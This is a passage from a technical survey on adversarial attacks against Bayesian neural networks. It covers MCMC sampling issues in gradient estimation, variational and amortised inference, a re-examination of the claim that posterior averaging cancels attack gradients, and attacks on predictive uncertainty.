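where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one draw. With $\rho = 0.9$ the last factor is 19, so 1,000 draws are worth about $1000/19 \approx 53$ independent ones. This number is the *effective sample size*.

The effective sample size depends on the quantity being averaged as well as on the chain. The same 1,000 draws estimate the average of $\theta^2$ about as precisely as 105 independent draws would, because the squares have a lag-one correlation of only 0.81. An attacker averages gradient contributions at the current input $x'$, so the effective sample size can change as the attack moves the input. The figures that sampling software prints for individual parameters may be a poor guide to the effective sample size for this gradient average.

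The harm also depends on the gradient estimator. In Algorithm 1, each posterior draw comes with a newly sampled outcome, and the noise from the outcomes is independent even when the parameter settings are not. If the parameters contribute variance $V_\theta$ and the outcomes contribute $V_y$, an average over $N$ draws from the AR(1) chain has a variance of about

$$\frac{19\,V_\theta + V_y}{N} .$$

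In the earlier regression example, with a slope of 2 and a posterior standard deviation of 0.1, $V_\theta$ is 0.01. The score-function estimate has a $V_y$ of about 44, so correlation in the chain raises its variance by less than half a percent. The reparameterised estimate has no outcome noise, so the same correlation raises its variance 19-fold. It is still far less noisy than the score-function estimate, but an attacker who switches to it should account for correlation in the chain.

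### Where the algorithms need independent draws

In Algorithm 1, the batch that estimates the distance to the target must be independent of the batch that estimates the slope. Two batches from one chain can be correlated, which brings back some of the bias that separate batches were meant to remove. Let $C$ be the posterior covariance between a parameter setting's contributions to the distance and to the slope. The table gives the resulting bias in the product of the two averages, for batches of 100 draws from the AR(1) chain after burn-in. These values hold when both contributions are linear in $\theta$ and each batch has its own sampled outcomes.

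| How the attacker forms the two batches | Bias |
|---|---|
| The same 100 parameter settings in both | $0.172\,C$ |
| Alternate draws from a run of 200 | $0.090\,C$ |
| First and second halves of a run of 200 | $0.009\,C$ |
| Two halves with 50 discarded draws between them | $0.00005\,C$ |
| Two separate chains | 0 |

Splitting a chain by putting alternate draws in each set removes only about half of the bias. Cutting the chain in the middle works much better, because only the draws near the cut are strongly correlated with draws in the other set. In the regression example $C$ is 0.015, so none of these choices would matter. They matter more when the sampled models disagree strongly, as neural networks can.

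Stochastic gradient descent also relies on fresh errors at each step. If the attacker keeps reusing one fixed batch, its errors never average out. Picking at random from a stored chain of 1,000 draws gives independent samples from that chain, so the attack converges on the predictive distribution of those 1,000 settings. Random selection does not bring the stored draws any closer to the posterior, and their average still differs from the posterior mean by about $1/\sqrt{53} \approx 0.14$ standard deviations.

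Arce and colleagues define the plug-in ratio in Algorithm 2 for independent posterior draws. The telescoping sum works only if each half of a level's sample has the same distribution as a full sample from the level below. A chain that has passed its burn-in meets this condition if every sample is an unbroken run and the attacker splits it in the middle. Splitting it into alternate draws violates the condition, because alternate draws are less correlated than an unbroken run of the same length. Restarting the chain for every level also violates it, because the second half is then closer to the posterior than the first. In both cases the estimate is biased again, and random levels do not correct the bias.

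Correlation between draws slows the decay of the corrections even when the sum holds. In the two-draw example, where the true gradient is 0.1, suppose the chain stays at its current setting with probability 0.95, which gives a lag-one correlation of 0.9. Two successive draws then differ only 5% of the time, compared with 50% for independent draws. The expected correction at level 1 falls from 0.1125 to 0.011, and the correction at level 2 is larger, at 0.017. The mean squared correction also rises from level 1 to level 2, whereas it would fall with independent draws. The fast decay begins only once the runs are much longer than the chain's correlation time, so most of the correction has to come from levels that are rarely sampled and require more computation. Keeping only every 50th draw, or drawing at random from a very long stored chain, largely avoids this problem.

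Arce and colleagues tested their gradient estimates for bias only on the linear model, where independent draws are easy to get, so we can infer little from the result about how Algorithm 2 performs on the NUTS draws from their wine-quality network.

### Removing burn-in bias with coupled chains

An attacker can remove burn-in bias exactly by running two chains that eventually meet. Jacob, O'Leary and Atchadé (2017), in *Unbiased Markov chain Monte Carlo with couplings*, start chains $X$ and $Y$ from the same initial distribution and move both by the same MCMC rule, with $X$ one step ahead. They draw the random numbers for the two chains jointly, so that each chain on its own still follows the MCMC rule but the two can land on exactly the same value. Once the chains meet, at a random time $\tau$, they stay together.

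For a quantity $h$ and any chosen step $k$, the estimate is

$$H_k = h(X_k) + \sum_{t=k+1}^{\tau-1} \left[h(X_t) - h(Y_{t-1})\right].$$

The derivation uses a telescoping sum, as MLMC does, but over time steps instead of sample sizes. The posterior average of $h$ equals its expected value at step $k$ plus the sum of all later changes, $\mathbb{E}[h(X_t)] - \mathbb{E}[h(X_{t-1})]$. Because $Y$ has the same distribution as $X$ at every step, $h(Y_{t-1})$ can replace $h(X_{t-1})$ without changing the expectation. Once the chains meet, every later term is zero, so the infinite sum becomes finite.

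For Metropolis–Hastings, the coupling draws the two proposals so that they coincide as often as possible and uses one random number for both accept/reject decisions. The chains meet when their proposals coincide and both are accepted. Wang and Wang cite an extension to HMC by Heng and Jacob (2019).

A single $H_k$ is noisy, so Jacob and colleagues average it over all steps from $k$ to a later step $m$. The result is an ordinary MCMC average with a burn-in, plus a correction that is zero whenever the chains meet by step $k+1$. By their rough calculation, removing the bias multiplies the cost for a given accuracy by

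$$1 + \frac{k + \mathbb{E}[\tau]}{m-k} .$$

With $k = 100$, $m = 1000$ and an average meeting time of 50, that is about 17% extra.

For Algorithm 1, one pair of chains can estimate the distance to the target and another can estimate the slope, which makes the product of the two estimates unbiased for any starting distribution. The attacker can store the coupled chains and evaluate them at each new input, because the posterior does not change during an evasion attack and the formula allows $h$ to be chosen after the run. However, reusing the same pairs at every step would repeat the same errors throughout the attack.

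The ratio in Algorithm 2 depends on the posterior only through two averages, so Wang and Wang's coupled-chain estimates can replace the independent draws in MLMC. In the setting they discuss, one ratio estimate needs about 4.4 coupled pairs on average, according to their formula $2p/(2p-1)$ with $p \approx 0.646$. The paper prints 2.58, which doesn't match this formula.

With the replacement, the estimates can be negative, so the plug-in ratio can now exceed the largest score in the sample. Wang and Wang's random shift moves individual estimates away from zero, but the average of a positive and a negative estimate can still be close to zero.

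Neural networks add a difficulty because the chains must reach identical parameter settings. Swapping two hidden neurons, along with their weights, leaves a network's output unchanged, so under the usual priors a network with three hidden neurons has six equivalent copies of every setting. Two chains can make identical predictions from different copies and never meet. Jacob and colleagues warn that a poor choice of starting distribution can badly harm the method and suggest trying several, especially when the posterior has separate peaks.

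Coupling was developed mainly for parallel computing, where thousands of processors each run a short chain and averaging across chains does not remove the burn-in bias. An attacker with one long chain has less to gain from it. In the AR(1) example, discarding 50 draws made the bias negligible compared with the random error of 0.14. Coupling cannot correct a sampler that converges to the wrong distribution, such as SGLD with a fixed step size.

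### What variational draws get wrong

Draws from a variational approximation $q(\theta)$ meet every independence requirement above. The attacker can sample as many as needed, split them in any way and use new ones at each step. The gradient estimates are then unbiased for

$$p_q(y \mid x) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, q(\theta)\, d\theta,$$

which is the PPD with $q$ in place of the posterior.

The approximation $q$ is often narrower than the posterior $p$ because VI minimises $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$. This divergence penalises $q$ heavily for putting probability where the posterior has almost none, but much less for missing a region that the posterior covers. Suppose two regression coefficients have a normal posterior with variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The best mean-field approximation has the correct means, but the variance of each coefficient is the reciprocal of the corresponding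 diagonal entry of the posterior's inverse covariance matrix, which is $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$ instead of 1.

The error in the epistemic variance depends on the input. At $x = (1, 1)$ the variance is $1 + 1 + 2 \times 0.9 = 3.8$ under the exact posterior and 0.38 under the approximation. At $x = (1, -1)$ it is 0.2 under the exact posterior and still 0.38 under the approximation, which is too large. Without the correlation, the approximation no longer distinguishes inputs with high epistemic uncertainty from those with low epistemic uncertainty.

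An attacker who uses the approximation to make the prediction less certain would therefore move the input in the wrong direction. Starting from $x = (1, 0)$, the exact variance rises fastest when the two inputs increase in the ratio 2 to 1.8, but the approximate variance rises fastest when only the first input increases. With an $L_2$ budget of 1, the attack computed from the approximation reaches $(2, 0)$, where the exact variance is 4.0. A single step along the exact gradient with the same budget reaches a variance of about 5.6.

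A point attack on the mean would be unaffected, because the approximation has the right means and the mean prediction of a linear model depends only on those means. For a neural network, the mean prediction also depends on the spread of the weights. A single normal distribution, even a low-rank one, usually covers only one of the posterior's separate peaks, so it misses any disagreement between networks at different peaks.

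A standard correction is to reweight the draws by their plausibility under the exact posterior, but it works only if the approximation is wide enough. In the two-coefficient example, the weights have infinite variance because draws from $q$ almost never land in the regions that should get the largest weights.

### The deployed model and the exact posterior

Whether any of this counts as an error depends on which predictor the attacker is trying to fool. Suppose a hospital stores 100 HMC draws and averages their predictions for every patient. The attacker's target is the average over those 100 draws, and anyone with a copy of the draws can compute its gradient exactly. The chain may have been too short and its draws strongly correlated, but those faults are part of the system being attacked. If the hospital uses a mean-field approximation, the target is likewise $p_q$, and an attack computed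 from the exact posterior would have the approximation error.

Some systems average $S$ new draws for each prediction, as Monte Carlo dropout usually does, so their predictions are random. An attacker who wants to raise the expected log loss of such a system should use the plug-in ratio with $M = S$ draws, which is unbiased for that loss, and omit the MLMC correction. In the two-draw example, the correction would point the attack in the wrong direction if the system used two draws per prediction.

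Distillation moves the deployed model even further from the posterior. Vadera and colleagues also tested Bayesian Dark Knowledge, which trains a student network to imitate the averaged predictions of an MCMC ensemble. They report that the student was only marginally more robust than an ordinary network and much less robust than the ensemble, although their use of the unweighted gradient may have exaggerated the gap. Even so, a company that deploys the student cannot rely on a robustness result for the ensemble.

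The exact posterior matters for claims about Bayesian inference itself, such as the claim that averaging over the posterior protects a model. *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness* (2021) points out that the existing guarantees concern the true posterior under idealised conditions that nobody can check in practice, and that attacks easily fool BNNs trained with approximate inference. Because the guarantees cover only the exact posterior, a successful attack on a variational model does not refute them, but the model's owner cannot rely on them either.

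HMC comes closest to testing such a theorem, although its draws are also finite and may have missed parts of the posterior. To check how much this matters, a researcher can compute the attack with one chain and measure its success on an independent chain. If the attack works only on the draws used to compute it, it has exploited that sample. Testing an attack on a variational model against HMC draws likewise shows whether it transfers to a closer approximation of the posterior.

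In their classification experiments, Arce and colleagues attack the uncertainty of a variational model for handwritten digits. They limit their conclusion to "VI-based BNNs", which they find vulnerable.

### When a network computes the posterior

So far the posterior has stayed fixed while the attacker changed the input. In *amortised* inference, a neural network maps an observation $x$ to an approximate posterior $q_\phi(\theta \mid x)$, where $\phi$ are the network's weights. Scientists use this to fit simulators. For example, a neuroscientist might simulate many voltage recordings from known cell properties, train a network to infer those properties from a recording, and then apply it to new recordings without running MCMC for each one.

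Changing the observation now changes the posterior too. If the attacker is after an expectation $\mu(x')$ as in a point attack, the gradient gains a third term:

$$\nabla \mu(x') = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla g + g\,\nabla \log p(y \mid x', \theta) + g\,\nabla \log q_\phi(\theta \mid x')\right].$$

Evasion is also harder to distinguish from poisoning, because the observation is both the input at prediction time and the data that determine the posterior.

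Gloeckler, Deistler and Macke (2023), in *Adversarial robustness of amortized Bayesian inference*, used PGD with an $L_2$ budget to attack the posterior itself. They searched for the change $\delta$ that maximises $\mathrm{KL}(q_\phi(\theta \mid x) \,\|\, q_\phi(\theta \mid x + \delta))$, estimating the divergence from reparameterised samples. They trained the networks on 100,000 simulations per task and attacked 10,000 new observations. On every task except a linear Gaussian one, the attack changed the estimated posterior by several orders of magnitude more than random noise of the same size. Under stronger attacks, the estimated posteriors concentrated on the wrong parameters.

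A large change does not by itself prove that the network is at fault, since the exact posterior also responds to the data. Take a parameter with a standard normal prior, measured with noise of variance $\lambda$. Shifting the measurement by $\delta$ moves the exact posterior by a KL divergence of

$$\frac{\delta^2}{2\lambda(1+\lambda)} .$$

A shift of 0.1 gives 0.0025 when the noise variance is 1, but about 0.5 when the noise variance is 0.01. So when an instrument is precise, even correct inference is sensitive to a change that looks tiny.

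Gloeckler and colleagues give several pieces of evidence that the network was the weak point. Simulations run with parameters drawn from the attacked posterior resembled neither the altered observation nor the original, although they should have resembled the altered one. The observations most vulnerable to attack also differed between types of network, which would be surprising if the attacks mainly exploited the simulator. Most directly, the researchers ran MCMC on the altered data for some tasks and found that the network's estimate matched the posterior poorly.

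Part of the effect may still come from data that the simulator could not have produced. In an epidemic model, one altered observation showed infections rising again after they had almost reached zero, which neither the simulator nor its noise could explain.

Averaging an ensemble of ten networks left it about as vulnerable as a single network. Gloeckler and colleagues had more success with a training penalty on the trace of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how fast $q_\phi(\theta \mid x)$ changes with the observation $x$. Training with the penalty took 250 seconds, compared with 60 without a defence and 2,790 for TRADES, a defence that generates attacks during training. A moderate penalty greatly improved robustness with little loss of accuracy. However, the penalty widens the posteriors, and a very strong one makes the network return the prior whatever the data. The penalty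 also worked on a simulator of a crab's nerve circuit with 31 parameters.

Later work tries to achieve robustness with fewer drawbacks. *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* (2025) adds a training objective meant to avoid trading accuracy for robustness. *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) keeps the trained network and adapts the data summary it receives. *Amortised and provably-robust simulation-based inference* (2026) distinguishes such fully amortised methods from partially amortised ones, in which a network learns the likelihood and MCMC still runs for each new observation. In a partially amortised method, an attacker could exploit errors in the learned likelihood, but the posterior would at least follow from that likelihood by Bayes' rule.

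Prior-fitted networks such as TabPFN don't sample parameters. According to *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), they train on millions of synthetic datasets and then approximate the PPD for a new table of data in a single pass. The network receives the training examples and the new input together, so an attacker with full access can differentiate the predicted distribution directly, without posterior draws or a ratio of averages.

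*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, 2025) finds that TabPFN and a similar model, TabICL, are fragile under targeted changes to the input. Attacks computed on them also fool random forests, the decision-tree method XGBoost and, to a lesser extent, other neural networks. One defence gradually replaces the training examples in the network's input with attacked versions, without changing its weights.

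The training examples can be attacked through the same route. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) corrupts them in several ways, for example by flipping the labels of the most central points. Four general kinds of corruption hurt an ordinary neural network fitted to the same data at least as much, so the damage they cause is not specific to amortised prediction. For changes to the new input, distinguishing a weakness of the Bayesian model from one of the amortised network would require running MCMC on the same model and altered input, as Gloeckler and colleagues did.

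## Does averaging over the posterior stop gradient attacks?

In 2020, Carbone and colleagues gave a mathematical argument that a BNN can resist gradient attacks even if every network in its posterior is easy to fool. They argued that the sampled networks are vulnerable in opposite directions, so their gradients cancel in the average. Feng and colleagues point out that within a year, several papers were treating the robustness of BNNs as well known. The gradients do cancel under some conditions, but this protects BNNs much less than their reputation suggests. The experiments that seemed to confirm the protection gave very different results when Feng and colleagues repeated them with a corrected attack and a larger budget.

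### The argument for cancelling gradients

A 28 by 28 pixel image is a point in a 784-dimensional space, and almost every point in that space looks like static. Images of digits form a thin set called the *data manifold*, which takes up very little of the space, like a sheet of paper in a room. From a point on the manifold, some directions run along it towards other plausible digits. The perpendicular directions, called *normal*, lead to images that the data source never produces.

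Carbone and colleagues need four premises:

1. There is unlimited data, covering the whole manifold.
2. The network is *overparametrised* and fully trained. It is wide enough to represent any smooth function, and it reaches zero loss everywhere on the manifold.
3. The prior is uninformative, so networks that fit the data equally well are equally probable.
4. The average runs over the exact posterior.

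Under the first two premises, all posterior draws make the same correct predictions on the manifold but can differ anywhere else. The loss is zero everywhere on the manifold, so it does not change along it, and any nonzero gradient must be normal to it. If the manifold filled the whole space around an input, there would be no normal directions and no gradient for an attack to use. Carbone and colleagues therefore attribute this kind of vulnerability to the data manifold having fewer dimensions than the input space.

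Now take one draw whose gradient at some input is $v$. Since the network can represent any smooth function, some other parameter setting gives the same predictions on the manifold but has the gradient $-v$. Carbone and colleagues construct it by adding a function that is zero on the manifold and has the required slope across it. Both settings fit the data perfectly, so they are equally probable under the third premise, and the exact posterior includes both. If all draws pair up in this way, the gradients cancel:

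$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta \mid \mathcal{D}}\left[\nabla_x L(x, \theta)\right] = 0 \quad \text{at almost every } x \text{ on the manifold.}$$

This is the unweighted gradient, but the weighted one vanishes too, because all draws agree on the manifold.

A two-draw example shows the best case for the theorem. Let $h$ be the signed distance from the manifold in one normal direction. Suppose the true class's logit exceeds the only other class's by $3 + 10h$ in one draw and by $3 - 10h$ in the other. On the manifold, both draws give the true class a probability of 0.95. A move of 0.4 in the right direction makes either draw alone misclassify the input. But at $h = 0.4$ the averaged probability is still 0.63, and it stays above one half however far the attacker moves in this direction, because the true class's probability rises in one draw as it falls in the other.

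### Do the gradients really cancel?

The proof in the 2020 paper by Carbone and colleagues shows that every network has a partner with the opposite gradient, but not that the two are equally common in the posterior. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper pointed out this gap. The same research group later agreed, in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, that the first paper had only conjectured that the gradients cancel, and supplied a proof.

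That proof assumes a *flat* prior over functions, under which adding any fixed function to a set of functions leaves the set's probability unchanged, so all normal slopes from minus infinity to infinity are equally likely. No probability distribution has this property, and the average slope is undefined because the positive and negative halves are both infinite. The follow-up acknowledges that the flat prior is not a proper distribution and suggests approximating it with a very wide Gaussian. A later revision proves the result for data that lie on a flat subspace, using Gaussian processes, the infinite-width limit of BNNs.

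When the data lie in a flat subspace, a simpler argument works without unlimited data or an infinitely wide network. In MNIST, some corner pixels are zero (black) in every training image. The first-layer weights on such a pixel are multiplied by zero, so the data do not constrain them, and their posterior is the same as their prior. If the prior is symmetric around zero, reversing the sign of all these weights gives an equally probable network with the same predictions on the data and the opposite gradient for that pixel. The average gradient for the pixel is therefore exactly zero. If all first-layer weights have independent normal priors centred on zero with the same variance, the argument extends to any flat subspace through the origin.

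Real images lie on a curved manifold rather than in a flat subspace. For example, shifting or rotating a digit traces a curve through pixel space. On such a manifold, no simple sign change pairs up the networks.

The theorem's premise of an uninformative prior also has a drawback, because it requires a wide prior, which can make a network less robust. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment by Blaas and Roberts (2021), who varied the prior of a variational BNN. Narrow priors made the network more robust but left it unable to fit the data, and wide priors had the opposite effect.

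### Loss gradients and output gradients

The 2020 theorem is about the gradient of the loss, and at zero loss this gradient vanishes for a much simpler reason. Another NeurIPS reviewer came close to it when proposing a shorter proof. Where the prediction matches the true outcome, the loss is at its minimum, so its gradient is zero. For squared error,

$$\nabla_x L = 2\,(f_\theta(x) - y)\,\nabla_x f_\theta(x),$$

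and the first factor is zero when the fit is perfect. Cross-entropy never quite reaches zero, but its gradient also shrinks as the probability of the true class approaches one.

According to the follow-up, the reviewer's proof requires the posterior to shrink to a single parameter setting, whereas a BNN's posterior keeps many separate peaks. But the point about the minimum holds for each draw separately, so it does not require the posterior to shrink. When the loss is zero, each draw's gradient is already zero before averaging. An ordinary network trained to zero loss also satisfies the theorem's conclusion, yet ordinary networks are easy to attack, so a zero loss gradient on the manifold is not enough to make a model robust.

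The follow-up's own theorem avoids this difficulty because it is about the gradient of the network's output. Individual draws can have large output gradients on the manifold, which averaging can cancel. This version also matters more in practice because an attacker can use the logits when the loss is too flat to be useful.

### One step off the manifold

Both theorems describe the gradient at points exactly on the manifold, but an attacker with a budget of 0.1 or 0.3 per pixel can leave the manifold immediately.

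Subtracting $40h^2$ from both logit gaps in the two-draw example leaves their slopes at $h = 0$ unchanged, so the slopes still cancel and FGSM has no direction to follow. But at $h = 0.4$ the gaps are now 0.6 and $-7.4$, and the averaged probability falls to 0.32, so the model predicts the wrong class. PGD can find this input if it starts slightly off the manifold, as many implementations do by first adding a small random change. At $h = 0.05$ the averaged probability already falls at a rate of 0.44 per unit of $h$, which gives PGD a gradient to follow toward the misclassified input.

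Gaussian processes show the same pattern in a model with an exact solution. Take training data on a flat subspace and the common squared-exponential kernel, in which $\ell$ is the distance over which the function typically changes. At height $h$, the mean prediction is

$$e^{-h^2/2\ell^2}$$

times the mean prediction directly below, on the subspace. The slope is zero at $h = 0$ and steepest at $h = \ell$. Meanwhile, the normal slopes of individual functions keep a standard deviation of $1/\ell$ (for a prior variance of one) however much data arrives. The revised follow-up reports both effects: the variance of the gradient does not vanish, and the average gradient is zero on the manifold but not off it.

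In this Gaussian process, the mean shrinks towards zero without changing sign, so an attacker who moves only in directions normal to the data subspace lowers the model's confidence without changing the predicted class. This is the strongest protection the argument could offer, but it depends on the kernel and on flat data, and it does not stop attacks that also move along the subspace. Feng and colleagues cite Grosse and colleagues (2018), who attacked both the accuracy and the uncertainty of Gaussian process classifiers, so infinite width does not guarantee robustness.

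A deployed model also averages a finite number of draws. If the normal slopes have a standard deviation of 10 across independent draws, the average of 100 draws typically has a slope of about 1. This tenfold reduction does not shrink FGSM's step, which depends only on the signs of the gradient's components. Carbone and colleagues note that a tiny gradient could still have a meaningful sign, and they ran their experiments partly to check this.

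### The early experiments

Carbone and colleagues attacked BNNs trained with HMC and VI on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. They used 500 images, an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.1 and 250 posterior draws per gradient. For comparison, they randomly raised or lowered every pixel by 0.1. The table gives the remaining accuracy.

| Data and method | Random signs | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
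| MNIST, HMC | 85.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| MNIST, VI | 95.6% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, HMC | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, VI | 74.4% | 83.4% | 91.6% |

In three of the four rows, random perturbations did more damage than either gradient attack. Carbone and colleagues took this as a sign that the gradients had vanished, as their theorem predicts. It is also a standard warning sign of a broken attack. An attacker can always use the random perturbation, so the HMC model on MNIST was at most 85% robust, even though its accuracy under PGD was 97.0%. That is no lower than its ordinary accuracy of about 96%, which suggests that PGD did almost nothing.

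They also found that on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the average gradient shrank towards zero as they included more posterior draws, with most of the decline in the first 100. On a two-dimensional toy problem, it shrank as they added neurons and training points. Both results fit the theorem, but they would look much the same if the gradients were tiny because the networks were very confident.

They also compared accuracy with robustness to FGSM across more than 1,000 networks. More accurate networks tended to be more robust if they were trained with HMC, but less robust if they were ordinary networks or VI networks trained on MNIST. The attack budgets differed between the three methods, so these results can show trends within each method but can't be used to rank the methods.

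A third NeurIPS reviewer noted that the attack experiment had no ordinary network for comparison. The follow-up paper added one, along with an ensemble of 100 ordinary networks trained from different starting points. On 1,000 MNIST images, PGD reduced the single network to 1.45% accuracy and the ensemble to 0.3%, but left the variational BNN at 89.8%. The follow-up concludes that the BNN's protection comes from the Bayesian posterior and not merely from averaging networks.

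The follow-up describes all three tests as the same evaluation, and this evaluation easily broke the ensemble, which averages 100 networks. The unweighted gradient alone therefore probably does not explain the BNN's apparent robustness. A more likely cause is gradients that round to zero, which Feng and colleagues also found in these BNNs.

The follow-up also tested ZOO, an attack that estimates the gradient by querying the model at slightly different inputs. ZOO was less effective against BNNs than against ordinary networks, and least effective against those sampled with HMC. This seems to rule out a fault in the computed gradients, but a very confident model can defeat ZOO in the same way, because the estimated gradient is zero when two nearby inputs return identical rounded probabilities. The budgets also varied between methods, as in the comparison of accuracy and robustness.

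Vadera and colleagues reported "excellent robustness" for ensembles sampled with SGLD. They attacked small convolutional networks with 40-step PGD, using budgets from 0.05 to 0.3 on MNIST and from 0.005 to 0.05 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Their explanation, less formal than the theorem, is that each network's decision boundary is largely arbitrary away from the training data, and averaging many such boundaries gives a smoother one that small changes to the input are less likely to cross. They also used the unweighted gradient and kept SGLD's step size fixed, so their draws did not come from the exact posterior either.

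Däubener, Frank and colleagues noted in *Efficient Calculation of Adversarial Examples for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) that attackers had already fooled BNNs by estimating the gradient from several posterior draws. Feng and colleagues credit the first negative result to Arno Blaas's 2021 doctoral thesis, which found no difference in robustness between an HMC-trained BNN and an ordinary network on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

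### Repeating the attack

When Feng and colleagues ran their corrected attack on Carbone and colleagues' models, they also tripled the original budget to 0.3. They report the new budget in their appendix but not in their results table.

| MNIST model | Attack | Reported accuracy, budget 0.1 | Re-evaluated accuracy, budget 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | FGSM | 96.0% | 11.62% |
| HMC | PGD | 97.0% | 2.19% |
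| VI | FGSM | 93.6% | 51.45% |
| VI | PGD | 93.8% | 0.07% |

Without an attack, the two models scored 95.89% and 97.35%. The fall from 97.0% to 2.19% reflects both a better attack and a much larger budget, and the table doesn't show how much each contributed. The results show that the models are not robust at the budget researchers usually use for MNIST, but not what a corrected attack would achieve at 0.1.

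Other results suggest that the faults matter at smaller budgets too. Feng and colleagues found the same double softmax and unweighted gradient in the code for *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness*. That paper reported 40% accuracy for HMC on Fashion-MNIST at a budget of 0.1, but Feng and colleagues estimate that a correct attack would leave about 6%. They also re-examined the defence by Zhang and colleagues on MNIST. At a budget of 0.16, according to their appendix, the original attack left 11.38% accuracy and the corrected one left 4.22%.

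### Four kinds of BNN against an ordinary network

Feng and colleagues then trained their own models with HMC, Monte Carlo dropout, mean-field VI and function-space VI. The table shows the accuracy of a small convolutional network under each method, with an ordinary network for comparison.

| Method | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, FGSM at 0.3 | MNIST, PGD at 0.3 | Fashion-MNIST, PGD at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
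| HMC | 99.26% | 21.44% | 0.57% | 6.73% |
| Dropout | 99.39% | 10.19% | 0.52% | 5.37% |
| Mean-field VI | 99.21% | 2.60% | 0.64% | 5.50% |
| Function-space VI | 99.27% | 41.94% | 0.60% | 5.45% |
| Ordinary network | 99.34% | 37.18% | 1.10% | 8.02% |

PGD defeated every model, and the ordinary network did slightly better than all four BNNs, though Feng and colleagues regard the differences as insignificant. The Fashion-MNIST column is especially useful because it uses the same budget as Carbone and colleagues, who had reported 82.6% for HMC on that dataset, though with a different network.

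A weak attack such as FGSM can make a Bayesian model look more robust than it is. On CIFAR-10, with a larger network (ResNet-18) and a budget of 8/255, function-space VI had 43.85% accuracy under FGSM and the ordinary network had 23.95%. Under PGD they scored 5.18% and 4.74%. Testing with FGSM alone would have suggested that the Bayesian method nearly doubled accuracy under attack.

None of this refutes the theorem. Feng and colleagues say they do not contest the analysis in the infinite limit, but that it does not seem to support the reported results. Three of their four methods do not sample the exact posterior, and their HMC runs were probably too short to do so. According to their appendix, these runs used 10,000 training images, 100 burn-in draws and 100 further draws, with each draw taken from a path of 20 steps of size 0.001.

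The theorem depends on the weights that the data leave unconstrained. With the standard random push, such a weight moves by about $20 \times 0.001 = 0.02$ per draw, but only about 0.2 over 100 draws because the pushes are in random directions and partly cancel. If the prior has a standard deviation of 1, most of these weights would keep the same sign throughout the run, so the draws would rarely include networks with opposite gradients. The appendix reports about 96% accuracy for this configuration, but the table reports 99.26%, so the final model may have used other settings.

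Carbone and colleagues list a longer run for the HMC network in their attack experiment, with 750 draws, each from a path of 10 steps of size 0.005. Over such a run, an unconstrained weight would move by about 1.4, enough for many weights to change sign. The corrected attack still reduced the HMC network's accuracy to 2.19% at a budget of 0.3. This is better evidence that sampling more of the posterior does not protect a network of this size, although even a chain that long may not have converged.

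### Smaller budgets and later tests

At a perturbation budget of 0.3, almost any undefended MNIST model fails, so the main comparison could not have shown a modest Bayesian advantage. Feng and colleagues therefore tested a range of smaller budgets while varying the prior, learning rate, weight decay and length of training. Robustness varied widely with these choices and with the random seed, but the BNNs had no marked advantage over ordinary networks.

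The revised follow-up reports accuracies under PGD at a budget of 0.1 of 86.4% for HMC, 50.8% for VI and 33.4% for ordinary training. Given how much robustness varied in Feng and colleagues' tests, a comparison of a few models could partly reflect differences in training, but the gap of 53 percentage points between HMC and ordinary training is too large to dismiss on that basis alone. Settling the matter would require attacking the HMC model at 0.1 with the weighted gradient and rescaled logits, and comparing it with ordinary networks trained in many different ways.

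Later work has not run this test. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) attacks a Bayesian neural network (BNN), an ensemble and an ordinary convolutional network with FGSM on MNIST, but only at budgets up to 0.05. It also includes PGD tests. In their unified-framework paper, Arce and colleagues test only variational BNNs, which they make robust by training on attacked inputs rather than relying on averaging.

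Feng and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether HMC would protect larger networks, because they lacked the resources to run it on them. The samplers that Sommer and Rügamer survey make such an experiment feasible, but without the accept/reject correction they would not satisfy the theorem's assumption that the posterior is exact.

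## Attacks on predictive uncertainty

A classifier's mistakes do less harm when high uncertainty warns people not to rely on them. A hospital might let a model handle the scans with low uncertainty and send the rest to a doctor. Without changing the predicted class, an attacker can raise the uncertainty of ordinary scans to give doctors needless work, or lower the uncertainty of a misread scan to keep it from reaching a doctor. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) calls these underconfidence and overconfidence attacks.

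### Entropy and its two parts

The usual measure of a classifier's uncertainty is its *predictive entropy*. If the PPD gives class $k$ the probability $\bar p_k$, the entropy is

$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_k \bar p_k \log \bar p_k .$$

Predictive entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all $K$ classes are equally likely. With natural logarithms and ten classes, the maximum is $\log 10 \approx 2.30$.

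Feng and colleagues split the entropy into an aleatoric and an epistemic part:

$$H(\bar p) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta \mid \mathcal{D}}\left[H(p_\theta)\right]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y; \theta)}_{\text{epistemic}},$$

where $p_\theta$ lists the class probabilities from one posterior draw. The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the individual draws. The epistemic part is the *mutual information* between the outcome and the parameters, which is the amount by which the entropy would fall, on average, if someone revealed the right parameter setting.

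The three draws from the first section gave one of two classes probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Their average is 0.6, which has an entropy of 0.67. The entropies of the separate draws are 0.33, 0.67 and 0.61. The average of these, 0.54, is the aleatoric part, and the epistemic part is 0.14 (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding).

Terminology varies between papers. Ledda and colleagues treat the entropy of the averaged prediction as aleatoric uncertainty, whereas in the formula above it is the total uncertainty. They treat the variance across draws as epistemic uncertainty.

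### Rejecting uncertain inputs

A system can filter predictions by accepting only those whose entropy is below some threshold. This is mainly done to catch *out-of-distribution* inputs, which come from a different source than the training data, such as a letter shown to a digit classifier. Posterior draws tend to disagree about such inputs, which raises the entropy. *Galaxy Morphology Classification* (2026) uses entropy this way as a baseline for spotting unfamiliar galaxy images.

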